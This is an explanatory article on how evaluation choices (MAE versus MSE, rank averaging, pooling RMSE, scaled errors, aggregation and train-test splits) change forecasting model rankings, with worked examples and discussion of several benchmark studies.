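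Averaging ranks limits the influence of any one series, because even a very bad forecast can only put a model in last place. But it doesn't remove differences that recur in most series, such as one model forecasting the median and another the mean. Suppose a retailer has hundreds of products like the one sold in packs of ten, and compares forecasts of 0 (the median) with forecasts of 4 (the mean). With enough test days, the forecasts of 0 will have an average rank close to 1 on MAE and close to 2 on MSE, so the two metrics will put the forecasts in opposite order.

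### Ten models on Alipay's traffic

*QuitoBench*, a forecasting benchmark published in March 2026, also averages ranks but finds larger differences between MAE and MSE. Each of its 1,290 series covers a different service on the payment platform Alipay, with five channels that record different types of traffic every ten minutes or every hour.

The researchers tested ten models. They trained five on Alipay's data: Crossformer, PatchTST, iTransformer, TSMixer and DLinear. They used three foundation models, Chronos-2, TimesFM-2.5 and TiRex, without further training. The developers of these models had already trained them on large collections of other series. The other two were simple baselines, exponential smoothing and the seasonal naive forecast.

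The researchers tested every model in 18 configurations. A model received 96, 576 or 1,024 past values and forecast the next 48, 288 or 512, handling the five channels either together or separately. Within each configuration, they moved the forecast origin forward one step at a time and averaged the errors for each series. They then ranked the ten models on each of the 23,220 combinations of series and configuration, and averaged those ranks.

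| Model | Training | Average MAE rank | Place | Average MSE rank | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossformer | Alipay data | 2.86 | 1 | 2.56 | 1 |
| Chronos-2 | Other data | 3.36 | 2 | 4.84 | 5 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | Other data | 4.21 | 3 | 5.00 | 6 |
| PatchTST | Alipay data | 4.35 | 4 | 3.33 | 2 |
| TiRex | Other data | 4.36 | 5 | 5.45 | 7 |
| iTransformer | Alipay data | 4.67 | 6 | 4.07 | 3 |
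| TSMixer | Alipay data | 5.51 | 7 | 4.56 | 4 |
| DLinear | Alipay data | 7.26 | 8 | 6.58 | 8 |
| Exponential smoothing | Baseline | 9.17 | 9 | 8.99 | 9 |
| Seasonal naive | Baseline | 9.25 | 10 | 9.63 | 10 |

The two rankings have a Spearman correlation of 0.733. Eight of the 45 pairs of models (18%) change order. The correlation is imprecise because there are only ten models, and a standard 95% interval runs from about 0.19 to 0.93.

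The correlation also depends heavily on the three weakest models, which rank the same on both measures. Among the top seven, it is only 0.21. Practitioners usually choose between models in that group, so the overall correlation overstates how interchangeable the two measures are for them. On individual instances, the same model was best on both measures only 54.4% of the time.

Crossformer comes first overall whichever metric is used, but some of the paper's other findings depend on the metric, although the paper concludes that they don't. For example, Crossformer has the best average MSE rank in all eight of the benchmark's groups of series, but a foundation model has the best average MAE rank in three of them.

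### Large errors or different targets?

The paper attributes the changes in the middle of the table to MSE's greater sensitivity to large errors. The foundation models might also have been forecasting medians while the others were forecasting means, which would help the foundation models on MAE and hurt them on MSE.

Part of this second explanation is certain, because the researchers used MSE to tune and train all five models that learned from Alipay's data, and to choose the version of each for the final test. Those models were therefore trained to predict the mean. The seasonal naive forecast has no parameters to train, and exponential smoothing is usually fitted by minimising squared errors.

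*QuitoBench* doesn't give the losses used to pretrain the foundation models. It describes an earlier version of Chronos, from 2024, as learning to predict which of 4,096 ranges the next value will fall in, but it tested Chronos-2. It also doesn't state whether it scored the foundation models' means or medians. Medians are common in related work, including the tests of TimesFM-3 and Chronos described earlier.

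The difference could matter on these data because the benchmark records the highest traffic within each ten-minute or one-hour interval. Short bursts therefore produce isolated high values, and if a model can't predict when they will come, its mean forecast should be higher than its median.

The changes in order also suggest a systematic difference between the two kinds of model. All eight pairs that change order consist of one foundation model and one model trained on Alipay's data. Chronos-2 stays ahead of TimesFM-2.5 and TiRex on both measures, and the five models trained on Alipay's data keep their order. Across the benchmark's eight groups of series, the average rank gets worse under MSE in 23 of the 24 results for foundation models and improves in 38 of the 40 results for models trained on Alipay's data.

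Models can also be ranked by averaging their errors instead of their ranks. The table shows where the top seven models place under each method. The last column ranks them by the average of the MSEs that the paper gives for the eight groups, which are of similar size.

| Model | By average MAE rank | By average MSE rank | By average MAE | By average MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossformer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
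| Chronos-2 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| PatchTST | 4 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| TiRex | 5 | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| iTransformer | 6 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| TSMixer | 7 | 4 | 4 | 7 |

Ranking these seven models by average MAE instead of average MAE rank changes their order in exactly the same way as switching from MAE ranks to MSE ranks, even though it involves no squaring. Chronos-2 has a lower MAE than PatchTST on more of the series, but PatchTST has a lower average MAE (0.299 against 0.314).

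Switching from MAE to MSE also lowers the foundation models' rankings when the researchers average ranks, but raises them when they average the errors themselves, moving TimesFM-2.5 from sixth to first. The rise comes from one hard group of series, where TimesFM-2.5 and TiRex have the lowest MSEs, at 565.1 and 569.9. Crossformer has an average MAE of 0.600 in that group but an average MSE of 586.5, so a few very large errors must account for nearly all the squared error. The group contributes about 97% of Crossformer's MSE over all eight groups.

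This is evidence against the simplest version of the paper's explanation, that the foundation models make the biggest mistakes. A version that applies within each series could still be true. The foundation models could have more uneven errors than their rivals on most series and still do better on the few that contribute most to average MSE.

The models trained on Alipay's traffic might also have benefited from learning how large its bursts can be, while the foundation models had to infer this from the past values they received. This would produce the same split between the two kinds of model, even if all ten forecast the mean.

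*QuitoBench* doesn't separate these explanations. Scoring each foundation model's mean as well as its median would help, as would retraining the other models on absolute error. The researchers trained a copy of TimesFM-2.5 with MSE to study the effect of more data, but they report only its MAE. The shift is consistent enough to make a difference in targets quite plausible, but the evidence doesn't establish it.

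### Where MAE and MSE agree least

*QuitoBench* divides its series into eight groups by classifying each as high or low in trend, seasonality and regularity. It calls regularity "forecastability" and estimates it from how concentrated a series is in a few frequencies. The table gives the correlation between the MAE and MSE rankings in each group.

| Group | Regular series | Irregular series |
|---|---|---|
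| Weak seasonality, strong trend | 0.976 | 0.806 |
| Weak seasonality, weak trend | 0.952 | 0.721 |
| Strong seasonality, strong trend | 0.794 | 0.442 |
| Strong seasonality, weak trend | 0.745 | 0.600 |

The paper emphasises that the rankings agree least on irregular series, where large errors can disturb them more. The average correlation is 0.87 for the regular groups and 0.64 for the irregular ones. But seasonality makes nearly as much difference, with averages of 0.86 for weakly seasonal groups and 0.65 for strongly seasonal ones. Strong seasonality doesn't obviously make errors more extreme, so the paper's explanation is incomplete.

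The foundation models' MAE ranks explain much of the pattern. These models do best on strongly seasonal series, so they have more places to lose there when the ranking uses MSE instead. In the group with a correlation of 0.442, they rank first, second and third on MAE but fifth, sixth and seventh on MSE. In the group with a correlation of 0.976, they are already fourth, sixth and seventh on MAE, so a similar penalty under MSE changes the ranking little.

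The same reasoning fits the results for different lengths of history. With 96 past values, the foundation models' average MAE is 33% higher than that of the models trained on Alipay's data, and the average correlation between the MAE and MSE rankings is 0.92. With 576 past values, the foundation models do better on MAE, and the correlation falls to 0.76. With 1,024, it rises to 0.86.

These correlations therefore depend on which models are compared as well as on the series. Adding several very poor models would raise them, and removing the foundation models probably would too.

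### A marketplace with 1,887 customers

Islam and Mohammed (2026) compare MASE and RMSSE on business data in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*. Their employer, Field Nation, runs a marketplace where companies hire technicians for on-site work. The data give the monthly value of each customer's completed work from January 2021 to July 2026 (67 months).

The study tested 25 methods, including six foundation models, on 1,887 customers with enough history. The methods forecast the next six months from up to eight origins, spaced three months apart. This gave 11,516 cases, each a customer at one forecast origin. Both measures divide a method's error by that of the seasonal naive forecast.

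The same four methods lead on both measures, but in a different order.

| Method | RMSSE | Place | MASE | Place | Cases scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepAR | 0.806 | 1 | 0.932 | 4 | 10,341 |
| N-HiTS | 0.809 | 2 | 0.929 | 2= | 10,341 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 0.831 | 3 | 0.926 | 1 | 11,516 |
| Moirai 2.0 | 0.833 | 4 | 0.929 | 2= | 11,516 |

Islam and Mohammed trained the neural networks DeepAR and N-HiTS on all the customers together. Both needed more history than some customers had, so their averages leave out 1,175 cases. If DeepAR's average RMSSE on those cases had been above about 1.05, its overall RMSSE would have been higher than TimesFM 2.5's. Customers with short histories could well be harder to forecast, so DeepAR might not have ranked first on RMSSE with those cases included.

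Islam and Mohammed also report each method's average rank on the 10,341 cases that all 25 could forecast. The best average rank, 10.33, belongs to a third method, IMAPA, which was designed for intermittent demand, followed by TimesFM 2.5 (10.43) and DeepAR (10.44). These gaps are well below the 0.37 needed for significance in their test. On MASE, the four leading methods are within 0.7% of one another. There is therefore much stronger evidence for a group of good methods than for a single best one.

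Across all 25 methods, the RMSSE and MASE rankings have a Spearman correlation of about 0.90. The two metrics order about 32 of the 300 pairs of methods differently, or 11%, compared with 18% in the Alipay data.

Some of these changes match what differences in target would produce. Median-12, which judging by its name forecasts the median of the last 12 months, ties with the classical method AutoTheta on RMSSE at 0.868 but beats it on MASE, 0.979 to 1.015. Croston's method, which estimates average demand, falls from 13th on RMSSE to 17th on MASE, while Chronos-Bolt, a foundation model, rises from 15th to ninth. The paper doesn't report each method's training loss or which summary of its forecasts was scored, so these examples are only suggestive.

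The company's existing method takes the value from the same month of the previous year and adjusts it for recent momentum. It ranks 23rd on RMSSE and 22nd on MASE, so better methods are available by either measure. Islam and Mohammed also compared a similar baseline with six simple methods on monthly M5 sales, and it came last for individual products on both measures.

Averaging the errors differently can still reverse a comparison with the existing method. LightGBM, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, has a lower average RMSSE (0.908 against 1.090) and MASE (1.002 against 1.216) than the existing method. But when Islam and Mohammed pooled the absolute errors from individual months for a Diebold–Mariano test, the existing method was significantly better (adjusted p = 0.0096). Both MASE and the pooled test use absolute errors, so squaring can't explain this reversal.

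Islam and Mohammed also describe a scaling mistake that reversed one of their results. Field Nation's system averages the forecasts of the three methods with the lowest RMSSE on a customer's earlier months. In the first analysis, this combination appeared much worse than always using the existing method. The researchers had divided the combination's RMSE by the seasonal naive forecast's MAE, but divided the other methods' RMSE by the seasonal naive forecast's RMSE. Since MAE can't exceed RMSE, the smaller denominator inflated the combination's score. With the correct denominator, the combination reduced RMSSE by 23.5% and MASE by 22.1% relative to the existing method.

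## How easy and hard test sets change the reported average

The rankings on Alipay's traffic and Field Nation's marketplace both depend on averages over many series, some much harder to forecast than others. A model's errors on a hard test set can be many times its errors on an easy one, so the method of combining them can change which model ranks first, even if the individual errors stay the same.

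### What makes a test set hard

Hewamalage and colleagues list features that make series hard to forecast, including sudden changes of level, changing variance, outliers, many zeros and short histories. Long forecast horizons also increase errors. These factors don't all affect model comparisons in the same way.

Random noise sets a floor under every model's expected MSE.

A sudden change of level adds the same amount to every model's errors. Suppose two unbiased models have MSEs of 1 and 4, and demand then jumps by 10 units for the whole test period, raising every error by 10. Since MSE is the squared mean error plus the variance of the errors, both MSEs rise by 100, to 101 and 104. The gap in MSE is still 3, but the gap in RMSE shrinks from 1 to 0.15. If no error exceeded 10 in either direction before the jump, both models now have the same MAE, 10.

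Errors also tend to accumulate over a long horizon. If a series is a random walk whose steps have a standard deviation of 1, the naive forecast's error $h$ steps ahead has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{h}$. In a 12-step forecast, the last three steps make up a quarter of the forecasts but about 34% of the expected absolute error and 42% of the expected squared error.

The horizon can change the ranking too. In *QuitoBench*, PatchTST had a lower MAE than iTransformer at 48 steps (0.252 against 0.260), but a higher one at 512 steps (0.344 against 0.335).

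### Three test sets and two winners

Suppose Model A and Model B forecast three test sets of equal size, all in the same units. The third set is much harder than the others.

| | Set 1 RMSE | Set 2 RMSE | Set 3 RMSE | Mean of the RMSEs | Pooled RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 10 | 4.00 | 5.83 |
| Model B | 2 | 2 | 8.5 | 4.17 | 5.17 |

Model A wins two sets of three and has the lower mean RMSE. Model B has the lower pooled RMSE, which treats all the forecasts as one large test set:

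$$\text{A: } \sqrt{\frac{1+1+100}{3}} = 5.83, \qquad \text{B: } \sqrt{\frac{4+4+72.25}{3}} = 5.17.$$

The hard set provides 83% of the sum of Model A's RMSEs, but 98% of its total squared error. The ranking, however, depends on the gaps between the models. On any one set,

$$\text{RMSE}_A - \text{RMSE}_B = \frac{\text{MSE}_A - \text{MSE}_B}{\text{RMSE}_A + \text{RMSE}_B}.$$

Taking the root before averaging therefore divides each set's gap in MSE by the sum of the two models' RMSEs. On each of the two easy sets, Model A's MSE is lower by 3, and dividing by 3 gives an RMSE gap of 1. On the hard set, Model B's MSE is lower by 27.75, and dividing by 18.5 gives an RMSE gap of 1.5. Model A has the lower average RMSE because its two gaps add up to 2, which is more than Model B's 1.5. Model B still has the lower average MSE, since its gap of 27.75 is larger than Model A's total of 6.

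MAE and MSE don't have this problem, because both are plain averages over forecasts. If set $i$ contains $n_i$ forecasts, the pooled values are exactly

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{\sum n_i\,\text{MAE}_i}{\sum n_i}, \qquad \text{MSE} = \frac{\sum n_i\,\text{MSE}_i}{\sum n_i}.$$

RMSE can't be averaged in this way. For sets of equal size,

$$(\text{pooled RMSE})^2 = (\text{mean of the RMSEs})^2 + \text{variance of the RMSEs}.$$

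For Model A this is 16 + 18 = 34, and for Model B it is 17.36 + 9.39 = 26.75. A variance can't be negative, so the mean of the RMSEs never exceeds the pooled RMSE, and equals it only if the model has the same RMSE on every set. Model A loses its lead under pooling because its RMSEs vary more than Model B's. The same result holds for sets of different sizes if the mean and variance are weighted by the number of forecasts in each set.

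Pooling gives larger test sets more weight, so the sizes of the sets can affect which model has the lower RMSE. If the easy sets had 100 forecasts each and the hard set only 10, Model A would have a pooled RMSE of 2.39, against Model B's 2.69. Model B has the lower pooled RMSE only if the hard set has at least 22 forecasts for every 100 in each easy set.

By default, the R function *rmse* combines results from several splits of the data by averaging their RMSEs, but it can also average the MSEs and then take the root. Varoquaux (2019), in *Why is cross_val_predict discouraged?*, argues for averaging first within each split and then across splits, because the result should reflect variation in the training data as well as in the test data. This is a reason to weight the splits equally, but it doesn't determine when to take the root. With test sets of 100, 100 and 10 forecasts, averaging the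 three MSEs equally and then taking the root would favour Model B, while averaging the three RMSEs equally would favour Model A.

A utility whose costs rise with the square of the forecast error should pool the squared errors. A researcher who treats each test set as one example of a kind of problem might prefer to weight the sets equally. Because "average RMSE" could refer to either method, a paper must state how it weighted the sets and whether it took the root before or after averaging.

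### What each remedy discards

Researchers can limit the influence of a hard test set in several ways, two of which need a simple forecast for comparison. Suppose the naive forecast has an RMSE of 4 on each easy test set and 20 on the hard one. Suppose also that its one-step RMSE in training was 4 for all three, because the shock that made the hard one difficult began after training.

| Summary of the three sets | Model A | Model B |
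|---|---|---|
| Average rank | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| Median of the RMSEs | 1 | 2 |
| Mean ratio to the naive forecast's test RMSE | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Geometric mean of the RMSEs | 2.15 | 3.24 |
| Mean RMSSE | 1.00 | 1.04 |

Model A wins on all five, but these wins are not independent evidence. Model B is better only on the hard set, and all five give that set less influence than pooling the squared errors does.

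The safest option is to publish one row per test set, as in the earlier table. This keeps each set's result visible, so a reader who cares mainly about shocks can see that Model B handles them better. But it gives no overall ranking, and a table with hundreds of rows is hard to read.

**Average ranks** discard the size of the errors. Model B's RMSE on the hard set could fall from 8.5 to 0.1 without improving its average rank. Hyndman and Koehler leave ranks out of *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* for this reason, and because ranks depend on how many methods are in the comparison. Adding one model with RMSEs of 3, 3 and 9 and another with RMSEs of 4, 4 and 9.5 would push Model A down to fourth place on the hard set. Model A's average rank would become 2 while Model B's stayed at 1.67, so Model B would rank above Model A even though neither model's forecasts had changed.

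The median reduces the hard set's influence even further. Model A's median would still be 1 if its RMSE on that set were a million. Hewamalage and colleagues note that medians and geometric means are less sensitive to outlying series, while the arithmetic mean can reveal such series.

**Ratios to a simple forecast** adjust for difficulty that affects both the model and the simple forecast. Model A's RMSE of 10 on the hard set is half the naive forecast's, so it no longer looks very bad. The ratios discard the absolute size of the errors and depend on how accurate the simple forecast is. Model B would have the lower mean ratio if the naive forecast's RMSE were more than a third higher on each easy set than on the hard one. That could happen if the easy sets had a strong seasonal pattern, which the naive forecast does not capture.

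Dividing a model's average error by the naive forecast's average error is better than dividing their individual errors. The naive forecast is sometimes almost exactly right, and dividing by a tiny error gives an enormous ratio. Hyndman and Koehler point out that ratios of individual errors have an undefined mean and infinite variance.

The **geometric mean** of a model's three RMSEs is the cube root of their product. Halving an error has the same proportional effect on this mean whether the set is easy or hard, even if it saves 0.5 units on one and 5 on the other. Dividing every model's RMSEs by those of the same simple forecast changes all the geometric means by one common factor, so the choice of simple forecast can't affect the ranking. With an arithmetic mean of the ratios, that choice can change the ranking. If one model has half the other's error on one set and twice its error on another,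 the arithmetic mean of the ratios is 1.25 whichever model is the denominator, so each model appears 25% worse than the other, whereas the geometric mean is 1.

A very small error on one easy test set can distort a geometric mean. A model with RMSEs of 0.01, 20 and 20 has a geometric mean of 1.59, which beats Model A's 2.15 despite very poor results on two of the three sets. Hewamalage and colleagues warn that a near-perfect score on one series can make a model the overall winner.

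**MASE and RMSSE** also divide by a simple forecast's error, but they take that error from the training data. They therefore adjust for a series that has always been volatile, but not for a shock during the test period. This is why Model A's lead in RMSSE is only 4%, the same as in the raw mean RMSE. If the third series had been as volatile in training, with a naive RMSE of 20, the mean RMSSEs would have been 0.33 and 0.48.

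### Win rates and skill scores in fev-bench

Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) combine two of these remedies in *fev-bench*, a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks from areas such as energy, retail and health. For point forecasts, they calculate each model's MASE on every task and summarise the results with a win rate and a skill score.

The win rate is the probability that a model has a lower error than another randomly chosen model on a randomly chosen task, with a tie counting as half a win. It is an average rank on a different scale. With $M$ models,

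$$\text{win rate} = 1 - \frac{\text{average rank} - 1}{M - 1}.$$

The skill score compares a model with the seasonal naive forecast. If $r_k$ is the model's error on task $k$ divided by the seasonal naive forecast's, and there are $K$ tasks, then

$$\text{skill score} = 1 - \left(\prod_{k=1}^{K} r_k\right)^{1/K}.$$

A score of 30% means the model's error is 30% lower than the baseline's in the geometric mean. Shchur and colleagues replace any $r_k$ below 0.01 with 0.01 and any above 100 with 100 to stop an extreme ratio from dominating. If we use RMSE and the naive forecast instead of MASE and the seasonal naive forecast, the skill scores in the three-set example are 69% for Model A and 53% for Model B.

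The two scores rank the 21 models similarly, ordering only 7 of the 210 pairs differently. Chronos-2 ranks first on both, but several models below it change places.

| Model | Win rate | Skill score |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 87.2% | 35.5% |
| TiRex | 77.0% | 30.0% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 76.1% | 30.2% |
| FlowState | 70.5% | 27.8% |
| Toto-1.0 | 66.6% | 28.2% |
| TabPFN-TS | 63.9% | 29.8% |

TabPFN-TS beats other models less often than FlowState does, but its average improvement over the seasonal naive forecast is larger. It must therefore have bigger margins on some tasks.

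The conflict is larger when Shchur and colleagues score nine quantiles of each model's predicted distribution instead of a single number. AutoETS, an automatic version of exponential smoothing, has a win rate of 33.0%, compared with 19.6% for the seasonal naive forecast. Yet its skill score is −26.8%, which means its average error is 27% higher than the seasonal naive forecast's. A few very bad results could explain this. Error ratios of 100 on five out of 100 tasks would raise the geometric mean by 26%, so rare failures can substantially affect even a capped geometric mean. On point forecasts AutoETS has a skill score of 2.3%, which suggests that its worst failures are in the ranges it predicts.

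Shchur and colleagues also test how much the results depend on the choice of tasks. They recalculate the comparisons 1,000 times, each time using 100 tasks drawn at random from the original 100, with repeats allowed. For the predicted distributions, the resulting intervals show no clear winner between TiRex and TimesFM-2.5. Giving each subject area equal total weight barely changes the ranking.

These checks concern how much weight each task gets. Within a task, the benchmark still takes an arithmetic mean over series and test periods, so a few hard series can dominate that task's MASE. Three of the tasks use M5 data and have 30,490 series each.

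### Easy and hard groups of Alipay traffic

*QuitoBench* shows that forecasting difficulty can vary widely within one company's data. Averaged over its ten models, MAE is 0.205 in the easiest of its eight groups and 0.749 in the hardest, a gap the paper gives as 3.64-fold. Both groups have strong trends, but the easiest is strongly seasonal and regular, while the hardest is weakly seasonal and irregular. The paper attributes the gap to regularity, although the groups also differ in seasonality. The gap between all the regular series and all the irregular ones is smaller, at 1.81-fold.

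Squaring the errors widens the gap between easy and hard groups. Crossformer's MAE is 3.6 times as high in the hardest group as in the easiest, but its MSE is 397 times as high. If every error had been 3.6 times as large, the MSE would have been only 13 times as high. The hardest group therefore contributes 97% of Crossformer's total MSE over the eight groups, but only 27% of its total MAE.

However, the hardest group doesn't always determine the ranking. The figures for each group show why Chronos-2 has a better average MAE rank than PatchTST but a worse average MAE.

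| Group | Chronos-2 MAE | PatchTST MAE |
|---|---|---|
| Strong trend, strong seasonality, regular | 0.163 | 0.173 |
| Strong trend, strong seasonality, irregular | 0.353 | 0.367 |
| Strong trend, weak seasonality, regular | 0.349 | 0.191 |
| Strong trend, weak seasonality, irregular (hardest) | 0.628 | 0.669 |
| Weak trend, strong seasonality, regular | 0.197 | 0.213 |
| Weak trend, strong seasonality, irregular | 0.235 | 0.256 |
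| Weak trend, weak seasonality, regular | 0.207 | 0.163 |
| Weak trend, weak seasonality, irregular | 0.397 | 0.392 |

Chronos-2 has a lower MAE than PatchTST in five groups, including the hardest. Its overall average is higher only because of one group of medium difficulty, the regular series with strong trends and weak seasonality, where its MAE is 83% higher. Its average rank within that group is only slightly worse than PatchTST's (3.92 against 3.35), so the large gap in MAE probably comes from a minority of the series.

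Using a geometric mean wouldn't improve Chronos-2's result relative to PatchTST's, because the gap in that group is also large as a ratio. Over the eight groups, Chronos-2's geometric mean is about 7% higher than PatchTST's, while its arithmetic mean is 4% higher.

One table in the paper appears to show a much stranger conflict between errors and ranks. In the hardest group, it lists exponential smoothing with the lowest MAE of all ten models, 0.390, but an average MAE rank of 8.87. This is possible in principle, because a mediocre but steady model can have the lowest mean error if all its rivals fail badly on a few series.

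The MAE of 0.390 for exponential smoothing in this group is almost certainly a mistake. Another table gives 1.061, which is consistent with the published ten-model average of 0.749. The MAEs of the eight models other than the two baselines add up to 5.334. Adding the first table's baseline figures, 0.390 for exponential smoothing and 0.417 for the seasonal naive forecast, would give an average of 0.614. Adding the second table's figures, 1.061 and 1.091, gives 0.749. The first table's baseline figures don't match the published average in seven of the eight groups.

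Crossformer can be compared with a simple forecast, the seasonal naive, on both the hardest group and the regular series with weak trends and weak seasonality. Crossformer's MAE is 3.9 times as high in the hardest group as in the regular one. Divided by the seasonal naive forecast's MAE, it is 0.55 in the hardest group and 0.43 in the regular one, which is only 1.3 times as high. Most of the difference in Crossformer's raw error therefore also appears in the simple forecast's error.

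### One market total or 1,887 customers

A forecaster can also change the difficulty of a test by adding series together before forecasting them. In Islam and Mohammed's tests, Field Nation's existing method ranked second of 19 on the total value of work in the marketplace, with no method significantly better, but 23rd of 25 on individual customers, with 19 methods significantly better.

Total spending is easier to forecast than individual customers' spending because one customer's rise often offsets another's fall. In a typical month, the total moves by 7% of its average level, while the median customer's spending moves by 32%. Almost any reasonable method can follow the total, so a simple one is only slightly less accurate. Methods differ more in accuracy when they forecast individual customers' irregular spending.

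The difference in measures might have caused the reversal. The ranking for the total used the weighted absolute percentage error (WAPE), which is the sum of the absolute errors divided by the sum of the actual values, and the ranking for the customers used RMSSE. Islam and Mohammed ruled out this explanation by also ranking the methods on the total by RMSSE, which moved the existing method from second to first.

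They also ruled out two other explanations. The existing method still ranked second on the total and 17th on individual customers when both comparisons used the same 19 methods and the same forecast origins. Weighting customers by their average monthly spending, so that large accounts counted for more, raised it only from 23rd to 20th of 25.

To see where the change happens, Islam and Mohammed sorted all 5,779 customers by size, divided them into groups and forecast each group's total.

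| Number of groups | Customers per group | Existing method's place among 19, by mean RMSSE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,779 | 5 |
| 5 | 1,156 | 14 |
| 25 | 231 | 14 |
| 125 | 46 | 17 |
| 625 | 9 | 17 |

The method's exact rank on the total is uncertain. It is fifth by RMSSE here but first in the earlier check, and both results come from a single series with few forecast origins. Its fall in rank after the first split is much clearer. Sorting customers by size probably makes that fall steeper, because it separates the largest customers from the rest. When Islam and Mohammed assigned customers to groups at random and ranked by WAPE, the method fell more gradually, from second to sixth, tenth, 15th and 16th.

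The same pattern appeared in monthly M5 sales. The baseline ranked last of seven methods on individual products, where all six others were significantly better, but first on Walmart's total sales by both MASE and RMSSE. The effect was weaker for Australian tourism, whose 304 individual series are already fairly smooth. The baseline again ranked first on the total and last on the individual series, where only one of the other six methods was significantly better.

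## Experiments that change the train-test split

Moving the boundary between training and test data also changes how hard the test is, and can change which model ranks first.

### Three changes at once

Suppose a researcher has 100 months of data and moves from a 70/30 split to an 80/20 split. The models now train on months 1–80 instead of 1–70, and months 71–80 drop out of the test period. The number of scored forecasts falls from 30 to 20, which raises the standard error of MAE or RMSE by about 22% if the errors are independent. If the models' ranking changes, the researcher can't tell which of these changes caused it.

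They can find out by separating them. First they hold the scored targets fixed at months 81–100 and train each model twice, on months 1–70 and on months 1–80. Any difference in the scores then comes from the training data. Next they hold the training data fixed at months 1–70 and score months 71–80 and 81–100 separately. Here is an invented example:

| Training months | Scored months | Model A MAE | Model B MAE |
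|---|---|---|---|
| 1–70 | 71–80 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| 1–70 | 81–100 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| 1–80 | 81–100 | 3.9 | 3.3 |

The 70/30 split pools the first two rows, so Model A wins with an MAE of 3.33 against 4.00. The 80/20 split uses only the last row, and Model B wins. Model A's lead of 0.67 has become a deficit of 0.60, a change of 1.27. Dropping months 71–80 accounts for 1.17 of this, and the extra training data for only 0.10. (A fourth row, with training on months 1–80 and scoring on months 71–80, would be cheating.)

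Having fewer forecasts mostly adds noise. To see how much, the researcher could score many random selections of 20 months from the original 30.

The forecast origins must also match. If every forecast starts where the training data end, month 81 is one step ahead for a model trained on 80 months but 11 steps ahead for one trained on 70. To isolate the effect of training, both models must forecast from the same origin with the same observations up to that point, even if only one model's parameters were estimated using the latest ten months.

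### Static splits and rolling origins

Tashman (2000), in *Out-of-sample tests of forecasting accuracy*, points out that researchers had paid attention to which series and error measures they used but hadn't formally analysed how to run the test. This made studies hard to replicate and compare. Tashman examines choices such as where to split the series, whether to use one forecast origin or several, and whether to re-estimate a model's coefficients as new data arrive.

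With a static split, researchers fit each model once, for example on months 1–80, and score it on months 81–100. Some make all 20 forecasts from month 80. Others move the forecast origin forward and give the model each new observation, but keep the parameters estimated on months 1–80.

Rolling-origin evaluation usually refits the model as well. For forecasts up to three months ahead, the steps are:

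1. Fit the model on data up to month 80 and forecast months 81, 82 and 83.
2. Move the origin to month 81, refit the model, and forecast months 82, 83 and 84.
3. Repeat until the origin reaches month 97, the last one with three months left to score.
4. Average the errors from the 18 origins, preferably for each horizon separately.

The training window can expand to include every past observation, or keep a fixed length and drop the oldest observation whenever it adds a new one.

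| Forecast origin | Static split | Expanding window | Fixed-length window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 80 | 1–80 | 1–80 | 1–80 |
| Month 81 | 1–80 | 1–81 | 2–81 |
| Month 90 | 1–80 | 1–90 | 11–90 |

An expanding window gives more precise parameter estimates if the series keeps behaving the same way, but a fixed-length window can do better if old data have become misleading.

*Evaluating time series forecasting models* (Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič, 2020) compared ways of estimating how large a model's future errors will be. *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting* (2021) reports that, in that comparison, the best estimates for series whose statistical properties change over time came from repeating a train-test split in several randomly chosen periods. The 2021 paper itself examines whether such methods identify the better model. This is a separate question because a method that understated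 every model's error by 20% would estimate the errors poorly but still rank the models correctly.

### One monitoring station in Elche

In *Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting*, García Crespi, Yubero Funes and Alfosea Simón (2026) predicted levels of PM10 (airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across) one to seven days ahead in Elche, Spain. They used three models: persistence (the naive forecast), SARIMA (a classical model based on past values and errors, with a seasonal pattern) and XGBoost (which combines many decision trees).

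Their main score is a skill score relative to a persistence forecast. They list both RMSE and MAE as accuracy measures, but define the skill score without specifying which error it uses.

On a static split, with 2017 to 2022 for training and 2023 for testing, XGBoost's error was 23% to 30% lower than persistence's at every horizon. With rolling origins from 2020 to 2023, an expanding window and monthly refits, XGBoost was 19% worse than persistence one day ahead and 7% to 14% better at five to seven days. SARIMA beat both at every horizon.

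The evidence for a reversal is weaker than the title suggests. The static test covered one year and the rolling test covered four, so the two methods were scored on different sets of days. The rolling skill is an average of monthly ratios, so a few months of unusually accurate persistence forecasts could distort it. Even so, XGBoost's one-day-ahead forecasts failed to beat persistence in 34 of the 47 months. None of the three experiments included SARIMA on the static split, so they don't show that XGBoost would have beaten it there.

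### The same test at 790 monitors

In *Quantifying Protocol-Induced Uncertainty in Comparative Predictive-Model Evaluation*, Monahan and da Silva (2026) checked whether Elche was a special case. They used the same three models and seven horizons at 425 European background stations (those not classed as traffic or industrial) and 365 US monitors.

Their design fixes the main flaw in the Elche comparison by testing both protocols on the same forecast origins. The test period is the last two years of each station's record, with a forecast origin at the start of each month. The static protocol fits each model once, on the first 75% of the data before the test period. The rolling protocol refits each model every month on data up to that month's origin.

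To measure how far a ranking moves, they use Kendall's $\tau$. This is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. The Protocol Sensitivity Score (PSS) averages over the seven horizons:

$$\text{PSS} = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{h=1}^{7}(1-\tau_h).$$

It is 0 for identical rankings, 2 for complete reversals and about 1 for unrelated rankings. Without ties, it equals twice the share of model pairs that change order. They also count a "winner swap" when the best model differs on at least four of the seven horizons.

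A PSS alone doesn't show whether the choice of protocol matters more than other small decisions. Monahan and da Silva therefore also made changes within each protocol, refitting every model but keeping the scored forecasts the same.

| Change | Europe: PSS | Europe: winner swaps | US: PSS | US: winner swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static split to rolling origins | 0.801 | 35.3% | 0.772 | 31.5% |
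| Rolling: refit dates moved by 15 days | 0.230 | 4.9% | 0.237 | 6.3% |
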